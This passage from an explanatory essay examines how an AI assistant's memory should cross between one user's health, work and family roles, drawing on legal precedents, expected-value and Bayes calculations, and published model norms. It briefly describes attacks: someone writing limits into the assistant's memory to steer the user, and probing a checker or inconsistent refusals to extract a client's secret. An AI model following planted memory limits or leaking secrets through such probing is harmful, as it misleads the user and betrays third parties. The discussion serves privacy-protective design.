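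Asking users for permission also has limits, because a user who agrees to share a memory may misunderstand what they are allowing. In a pilot for *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026), 20 adults tried to predict which uses of a memory a permission would allow. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one use. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, so the proportions may not hold for other people.

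None of these studies surveyed a representative sample of people about which of their roles they would keep apart. The findings support giving people a choice and using memory sparingly, but don't show which default most people would want.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

A designer could try to settle each case by comparing expected benefit with expected harm. Let p be the chance that a fact helps, B the benefit if it does, q the chance that it leaks and H the harm if it does. The assistant should share the fact between roles if:

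p × B > q × H

The numbers below are invented unless stated otherwise. One point is the value to Maya of one conveniently short answer. Her preference for short answers "leaks" when it affects an answer in an unwanted way, such as by causing the assistant to leave out a warning.

| Fact and use | p × B | q × H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, in a routine message to her family | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 1% × 5 = 0.05 | Share |
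| Short answers, when she asks about her medicine | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 10% × 100 = 10 | Withhold |
| Pregnancy, in one plan of client visits | 50% × 20 = 10 | 0.25% × 1,000 = 2.5 | Share |
| Pregnancy, in that plan and then 40 emails to her team | 50% × 20 = 10 | 9.5% × 1,000 = 95 | Withhold |

Some evidence supports the 10% in the second row. In Cahyono's tests, the saved preference for short answers raised the share of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers that lacked critical information by 10 percentage points, from 4% to 14%. The increase was 7 points for GPT-6 Luna and 47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All of those questions involved information the user needed, so the risk in a routine family message should be much lower. The rule therefore gives opposite results for the same harmless-looking preference in two different roles.

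The pregnancy example also shows that a single use of a fact can be worth the risk when a standing permission is not. The 0.25% is roughly GPT-5's average risk per fact per task in CIMemories. At that rate, it is worth letting the assistant take Maya's maternity leave into account once, for the plan. But if she makes the fact available to all her work chats, the emails add risk without adding any benefit. Over 40 emails, the chance of at least one leak reaches about 9.5%, and the expected harm is far greater than the value of a better plan. An assistant that asks "May I use this at work?" is requesting the standing permission in the last row, even if Maya has only the plan in mind.

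### Where the calculation fails

Suppose Maya's brother stands to lose a large sum if his customer becomes insolvent. A warning has a 60% chance of helping him, which would be worth 5,000 points. There is a 0.1% chance that someone traces the warning to Maya, which would do 100,000 points of harm. The expected benefit is 3,000 points and the expected harm is 100, so the rule favours using the client's secret.

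This is the wrong answer, because Maya's duty covers use as well as disclosure. If the assistant became better at hiding where its advice came from, q would fall and the rule would favour the breach even more strongly. Adding the client's own losses to H, since a supplier who demands early payment might hasten the insolvency, would not repair the rule. Maya or the assistant's provider would then be deciding on the client's behalf how much benefit justifies using the secret, which the client never agreed to. The client has to permit any use of the fact, and expected benefit can only help to choose among the permitted uses.

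The numbers are hard to estimate even for Maya's own facts. In the third row of the table, the answer changes from "share" to "withhold" if q rises from 0.25% to anything above 1%. CIMemories cannot establish whether q is above 1% in her case, because its leakage rates differ widely between models and leave out secrets that a reader could infer.

Estimates of the benefit are no more reliable. A company might use a language model to judge which answers its users would prefer, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* such judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did. A company that relied on them would overestimate p and share too much. If Bogen is right that the company profits from knowing more, it would also have a reason not to look for the error. The benefit of a rare warning is even harder to estimate because it is the product of a tiny probability and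 the very large harm avoided.

### Three possible defaults

Someone has to choose the default settings, and many users may never change them. Dash and colleagues found that users rarely ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study said they would never use a switch on each message because they don't notice when an assistant saves a memory.

| Default | What happens to Maya | Whom it favours | Who bears the cost |
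|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | She can get the warning about her medicine, but any of her secrets can reach any chat | People whose needs are the same everywhere; people who find it hard to repeat themselves; the provider | People with several audiences; clients and employers |
| All separate | Her secrets stay in their roles, but she gets no warning | Clients and employers; people with a fact that could cost them a job or a relationship | People who must repeat themselves; anyone with a danger in one role that matters in another |
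| Shared by type of fact | It depends on how the designer sorts her facts | People whose facts fit the designer's categories | People whose secrets fall into a shared category |

Sharing everything between roles is the easiest default for users with few secrets. A wheelchair user who wants every restaurant and hotel to be accessible loses little and saves a lot of typing. The drawbacks affect people whose roles involve different audiences, and third parties who had no say in the setting.

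The argument for starting with separation is that its mistakes are usually easier to correct. If the assistant doesn't know something, Maya can tell it, but she can't take back a sent email. Telling the assistant works well for missing background but badly for missing warnings, because she would have to notice the gap first. Separation also keeps the assistant from using some helpful memories, and this loss can grow quickly, as it did with strict filters.

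Sorting by type seems a sensible compromise, and developers have already proposed versions of it. *MemOS* (2025) describes a memory system that keeps one user's memories as a "parent" separate from those as a "manager". The system also stores the user's tone and response preferences in personal units that help shape the model's answers. If those units apply in every role, Maya's preference for short answers would also apply to her questions about her medicine, where short answers do the most harm.

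Classifying facts by what they do may work better than classifying them by subject. Under guidelines that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote, models may not use memories from another subject unless the user connects them to the question or they provide an essential constraint, such as a dietary restriction in meal planning. Maya's drowsiness would count as a constraint on long drives. But her pregnancy also constrains when she can travel, so this default would allow both facts into the plan and could still expose one of them in the email.

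People sometimes solve this problem by stating the need and leaving out the reason. Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed gave assistants an instruction instead of a diagnosis. Maya could save "no drives over two hours" for her work chats, and the assistant would suggest trains without any record of her medicine there. "No visits after March" would work less well, because her colleagues could guess the reason from it.

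Separation is the only one of the three defaults that doesn't sacrifice clients' and employers' confidentiality for Maya's convenience. For facts about Maya herself, a reasonable default would depend on the reader. It would bring her practical needs into chats that only she reads, and keep everything private out of text for other people until she agrees to include it. This default would still not suit someone who, like the person in Taheri and colleagues' study, wants to control only who can open the account.

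## When a fact should cross from one role to another

A barrier that keeps Maya's health information out of her work also blocks the warning about the long drives, because the assistant can't tell that she needs it. The application could let the assistant read her health memories to check, but that would remove the barrier before anyone had decided whether to lower it.

A crossing is the deliberate, authorised passage of a fact from one role to another. A person or system must see enough of both roles to know when a crossing is needed. Therapists, lawyers and bankers face the same difficulty with confidential information, and their rules cover who decides whether to disclose it, how much they may disclose, and who is responsible if nobody does.

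### When professionals must warn, and when they may

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in California. Her parents said that two months earlier he had told his student health psychologist he was going to kill a young woman, and that the psychologist could easily have worked out it was Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family.

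In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California let the parents of a woman killed by a patient sue his therapists. The court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the potential victim or telling the police. The therapist may disclose a confidence only if it is necessary to avert the danger, and must do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as possible.

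Professional bodies had objected that therapists are bad at predicting violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary but thought the lives that might be saved justified them. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted violence. He would not have held a therapist liable for failing to predict it, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for doing so. The same objection would apply to an assistant that had to guess which of its users' remarks pointed to a danger.

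The judgment also mentions a doctor's more ordinary duty to warn a patient whose medication makes driving dangerous to others. This duty fits Maya's case almost exactly. The warning goes to the patient, so it doesn't breach confidentiality, and the doctor can give it without seeing the patient's work calendar.

Lawyers have more freedom to stay silent. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer may reveal a client's information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", but only as much as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary. A lawyer who chooses not to use this permission should not face discipline, according to the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*. Some states require lawyers to disclose in the same circumstances, including North Dakota, under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality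 of Information* (2016), and Illinois.

Even a rule that requires disclosure can have a high threshold. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* (2017) concerns a client who was addicted to heroin and appeared severely impaired in court. His lawyer asked whether he had to tell the judge to save the client's life. The association answered that the addiction alone did not always require disclosure, because the danger was too remote and uncertain, though a history of suicide attempts could change the answer. Relevant factors include how likely the harm is without disclosure, whether it is irreversible, whether the victims are unaware of it, and how much disclosure would hurt the client. By these standards, an assistant would have no good reason to tell Maya's employer about her medicine, because the risk on any one drive is far from certain and the assistant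 can warn Maya herself.

Financial harm gets much less protection. The American Bar Association's rule lets a lawyer disclose information to prevent or repair someone's financial loss only if the client is using, or has used, the lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud. A client that is running out of money does not meet this condition, however much its suppliers stand to lose.

### Crossing the wall on the record

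Banks sometimes deliberately take people over an ethical wall, a practice called wall-crossing. For example, before a company announces a large sale of shares, its bank may ask a few investors whether they would buy. In European law, this is a market sounding, and it often involves telling investors something that could move the share price.

Under Article 11 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a bank first decides whether sounding out an investor will disclose inside information. It records its conclusion and reasons, which regulators can ask to see. It then gets the investor's consent to receive the information, and tells the investor to keep it confidential and not to trade on it.

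A 2024 reform made the main procedure optional. A bank that follows it is still protected from the charge that it disclosed the information unlawfully, a protection called a safe harbour (Clifford Chance, 2024). According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the bank must assess every sounding and record its reasons even if it doesn't use the safe harbour. It must also generally tell investors when the information is no longer inside information.

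The investor has to consent because an investor who hears about the sale can no longer trade freely in the company's shares. Investors can tell from the request for consent alone that something is happening, so the detailed rules on EUR-Lex provide for a list of investors who do not want soundings, either at all or for certain kinds of transaction.

An assistant could keep a similar record of each crossing, listing the fact, the two roles, who authorised it, the reason and the date the permission ends. Maya could then find out why her work plan contained no long drives. But the record would itself connect her roles, so it would have to stay where only she could read it.

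The bank's procedure also involves two permissions, one to release the information and one to receive it. The bank normally has the first because it acts for the company whose information it is sharing, and the investor then gives the second. Maya can give both permissions herself when the assistant uses information about her medicine in her work. She can agree to receive the information about the insolvency, but she has no authority to release it.

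### An adviser who owes both sides

An adviser with two clients sometimes can't satisfy both. In 1990, the Blackpool solicitors Barker Booth & Eastwood acted for the developer Ian Hilton and for Neil Bromage, who was buying the flats that Hilton planned to build. Estates Gazette's *Law lords issue guidance on professional conflicts of interest* gives the price as £350,000 for six flats. Bromage was a former bankrupt who had recently left prison. The solicitors knew this because they had represented him at his fraud trial (Getzler 2006, *Fiduciary Duty*). They didn't tell Hilton, and they secretly lent Bromage the deposit, and the deal collapsed.

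According to the Law Gazette's *No need to give up client secrets, court tells solicitors*, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2002 that the firm should not have acted for both men, but that it had no duty to tell one client the other's secrets. The House of Lords unanimously reversed this in *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* (2005), holding that a solicitor who accepts conflicting duties must fulfil both and can't favour one client over the other. The firm had taken on inconsistent contractual duties, and its duty to one client was no defence to a claim that it had broken its duty to the other, according to CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides*. In *Moody v Cox and Hatt* (1917), the judges had already warned solicitors that acting for both seller and buyer carried a serious risk of liability to one or the other.

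The ruling made the firm pay for getting into a position where it would wrong somebody whatever it did, which it should have avoided before taking on the second client. It did not permit the firm to reveal Bromage's past. The secret loan makes the case an imperfect guide, because the firm had done more than keep quiet.

Maya is in a milder version of this position if she advises her brother about his customers while working for one of them. Informal advice may not create the duties of a paid engagement, but her duty to her client is a good reason to leave that customer out of it. It is less clear whether the company that provides the assistant is in a similar position. Lord Walker noted in *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* that a solicitor's duties depend partly on the terms of the contract, so a provider that promised separate roles could argue that users had also agreed to go without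 the warnings this separation prevents. No court in these cases had to decide whether users can rely on an assistant to warn them.

### Asking Maya first

The simplest way to get permission to move a fact between roles is to ask Maya in a private chat, since she can judge the risk better than the software can.

But whatever asks the question must already have information that connects the two roles. The assistant can avoid this by asking in the role where the fact originates, as the doctor does. When Maya mentions the new medicine in a health chat, the assistant can tell her that it causes drowsiness and ask whether she drives long distances. If she says yes, it can offer to keep long drives out of her work plans. This works without giving the health chat access to her calendar or the work planner access to her health information.

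Asking early fails when the danger arises later. Maya might take the medicine for months before a new job adds the long drives, and the assistant would have to notice the new job while acting in another role. Asking at the time of use avoids that, but asking "May I consider your new medicine?" in the work chat mentions the medicine there before she has agreed. The assistant might then save it as a workplace fact, and her employer could read the question if she is using the firm's account. A notice outside the chat, visible only to her, would be safer.

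A provider could abuse these requests by asking for more than the task needs, or by asking so often that she agrees without reading. The method also fails when nobody is there to answer, so an agent that books her visits overnight would have to leave the long drives unbooked until morning.

### Passing on the limit without the reason

The duty in *Tarasoff* to preserve as much privacy as possible suggests that only the useful part of a fact should cross from one role to another. For example, Maya gives the work planner a limit on long drives without mentioning her medicine.

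How much a limit reveals depends on how many other explanations there are for it. Let S be the secret and G the signal that somebody sees. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the secret is true, given the signal, is:

P(S | G) = P(G | S) × P(S) / [P(G | S) × P(S) + P(G | not S) × P(not S)]

A signal reveals nothing about the secret if it is equally likely whether or not the secret is true. The table uses invented numbers to compare four signals.

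| What somebody sees | Secret | Chance before | Chance of the signal if true | Chance of the signal if false | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya avoids long drives | She takes a medicine that makes her drowsy | 5% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Maya has no visits after March | She is pregnant | 5% | 60% | 3% | 51% |
| The assistant refuses to discuss one customer | That customer is insolvent | 2% | 100% | 1% | 67% |
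| The assistant refuses to discuss any customer's finances | One particular customer is insolvent | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

A designer can't tell from a limit's wording alone whether it is safe to share, because that depends on what colleagues already know and consider normal. Many people dislike long drives, but few have no visits at all after a certain month, so a limit on visits would stand out more.

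A limit without a reason can also go out of date. Maya might finish the medicine in six weeks and still be taking trains a year later. Banks have to tell investors when inside information loses its status, and an assistant could likewise give each limit an end date, then ask her in the health role whether to renew it. Without the reason, Maya might also override a limit that still applies, for example if a client insists on a meeting three hours away and she doesn't remember that the limit was for her safety. The planner could show her a private notice that the limit came from another role, with directions for finding the reason.

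The planner would follow a limit such as "avoid this supplier" without knowing the reason for it, so someone who could write to the memory of Maya's assistant could use limits to steer her. A limit should therefore cross to the planner only if Maya has approved its exact wording.

### A checker that sees every role

A third design lets one component read all of Maya's memories but send only a few fixed signals. It might read the finished plan of visits and return either "no concern" or "check your health notes before you drive". Because the signals are fixed, it can't repeat a diagnosis. It can also catch a danger that arises long after she mentioned the medicine.

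The signal should go to Maya, not to the model writing for her. If "check your health notes" enters the model's context, it can influence the email to her team. If it appears in a separate notice, it influences only Maya, who already knows the facts behind it.

Even fixed signals carry information, and repeated ones carry more. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose Maya's brother has 16 customers, one of them insolvent, and shares a chat with the assistant, whose checker objects whenever a plan relies on a company in trouble. He could submit a plan that relies on eight of the customers, see whether the checker objects, and keep halving the list in this way. Four plans would identify the insolvent customer. A limit on checks would slow him down, but the reliable solution is to keep the client's secret from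 the checker when it works for the family role.

The checker also has to use judgement, which exclusion was supposed to make unnecessary. Like the risk managers in Haselmann and colleagues' study, it has access to information on both sides of the wall. The provider could misuse that access by using it for advertising as well as safety.

False alarms may be the most common failure. Suppose that one in 500 of Maya's plans contains a real danger, and that the checker catches 90% of the dangerous plans but also objects to 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would give 18 good warnings and about 200 needless ones, so only about one warning in 12 would point to a real danger. The judges in *Tarasoff* could accept needless warnings because lives were at stake and therapists would seldom give such warnings. Maya would see needless warnings every week and might learn to dismiss all warnings.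 The checker would do better if it looked only for a short list of serious dangers, such as those involving medicines and driving.

### Declining without giving the reason

The assistant can also refuse a task that would draw on a secret, which avoids bad advice from an adviser who can't speak freely. Barker Booth & Eastwood should have done something close to this when the second client arrived.

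A bare refusal can still disclose the secret, as the third row of the table shows. Refusing to discuss any customer's finances avoids this, but it deprives Maya's brother of useful comments on 15 healthy companies. The assistant also has to apply the rule from the start, because if it began refusing in the week the client got into trouble, the timing would reveal the secret.

Anyone who can ask questions can exploit an inconsistent refusal by changing one name at a time until the assistant stops answering. A provider could also use unexplained refusals to hide a poor product, because users couldn't tell them from refusals that protect a secret. In the medicine case, if the assistant refused to plan the visits, Maya would have to plan the drives herself, still without a warning.

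When the client's memories are excluded, the assistant does not need to refuse anything and can comment on all 16 customers using public information and the brother's own figures.

### The medicine

The drowsiness is information about Maya, and the warning goes to her. Warning her also helps protect other people on the road. It may therefore be enough to ask her permission to give the work planner a limit on long drives, ideally when she first mentions the medicine.

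She might decline the limit, perhaps because the medicine no longer affects her. By then the assistant would have told her about the risk, as a doctor would, and could reasonably leave the decision to her. It would need to be much closer to the certainty that the lawyers' rules require before telling her employer against her wishes.

Maya already knows about both the medicine and the drives, but she had not connected them, and the assistant does so while she can still book a train. Such a reminder is most useful when the user is likely to have overlooked something serious, and of little use when they are already thinking about it. The reminders of his divorce annoyed Del Rosario partly because he had not forgotten it.

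### The insolvency

Maya's consent isn't enough to justify disclosing the insolvency, because it is the client's secret. Her brother risks a financial loss, which even the lawyers' rules, which don't bind her as an accountant, would accept as a reason for disclosure only in a case of crime or fraud. A lawyer in her place might be allowed to speak if the client were deceiving her brother into supplying goods on credit by using accounts she had prepared. Maya would need to take that question to her firm or professional body, and an assistant shouldn't decide it in a chat about her brother's business plan.

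Raising the fact doesn't help her either. She probably remembers that her brother supplies a client that is about to fail. A reminder would mainly make it easier for her to use the secret, by giving her a well-phrased suggestion about payment terms that she might have hesitated to write herself.

The assistant could remind her of her duty instead. The American Bar Association's rule lets lawyers share limited information to detect conflicts of interest when they change firms, provided that this doesn't harm the client. The assistant could do something similar with a list of client names. Whenever one appeared in Maya's family role, it would show her a private notice that the company was a client. The notice would appear for every client, solvent or not, so it wouldn't reveal the insolvency, and the component that sent it wouldn't need access to the client's affairs.

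Maya could then leave that customer out of her advice. Her brother may still get some protection, because any competent reviewer of a business plan, even one who didn't know the secret, would warn against relying heavily on one customer and suggest credit checks on the largest ones.

### What a walled assistant can honestly say

Suppose Maya asks in the family role, "Do you know anything about this customer?" An assistant that relies on discretion has read about the insolvency, so it would be lying if it answered "No". One that relies on exclusion has nothing about the client in its context, so "No" is true of the model. But Maya told the product about the insolvency last week, so she may conclude that it lost the information or never saved it.

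"I have no access here to what you've told me about your clients" is more accurate. It describes the barrier without confirming that any particular fact exists, as long as the assistant gives the same answer about every company. If the assistant mentioned the barrier only when it was withholding something, it would reveal as much as a selective refusal. The "not found" response in Liu's system would mislead a person who took it to cover everything in storage. "Nothing available here" would be true whether the fact was absent or forbidden.

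The assistant also has to be careful with reassurance. In the Hilton case, according to the Law Gazette, the deposit that the solicitors lent made Bromage look like a man of means. An assistant can create a false impression without meaning to if it says that all of a brother's customers are sound when a barrier has kept it from checking one of them. It should say what it based its opinion on, such as the figures in the plan.

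The norms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models' behaviour would allow an assistant to say openly that a barrier exists, but not to give a false denial. Under Anthropic's constitution (January 2026), Claude should avoid both lies and false impressions created through technically true statements. It may decline to share information, but should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions) counts deliberately withholding important information as misleading the user, but allows the assistant to withhold what it has to keep confidential.

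Both documents take a more cautious approach to preventing harm than the judges did in *Tarasoff*. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should provide safety information when somebody is in imminent danger, but should not look for dangers outside the conversation. Under the constitution, Claude should give more weight to not causing harm than to intervening in harms that nobody has asked it to address. Telling Maya about her medicine would fit both documents, but contacting her employer would fit neither. OpenAI revises the Model Spec often, so these details may change.

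Neither version sets rules for one person who has several roles. Both rank instructions by who gives them, with the model's developer first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. Maya is the user whether she writes as an accountant or as a sister, so her instructions carry the same authority either way. Under both versions, the model should also consider harm to other people, so it might refuse to use the insolvency for her brother's benefit. But to do so, it would have to recognise from whatever its memory had recorded that she had no right to share the secret.
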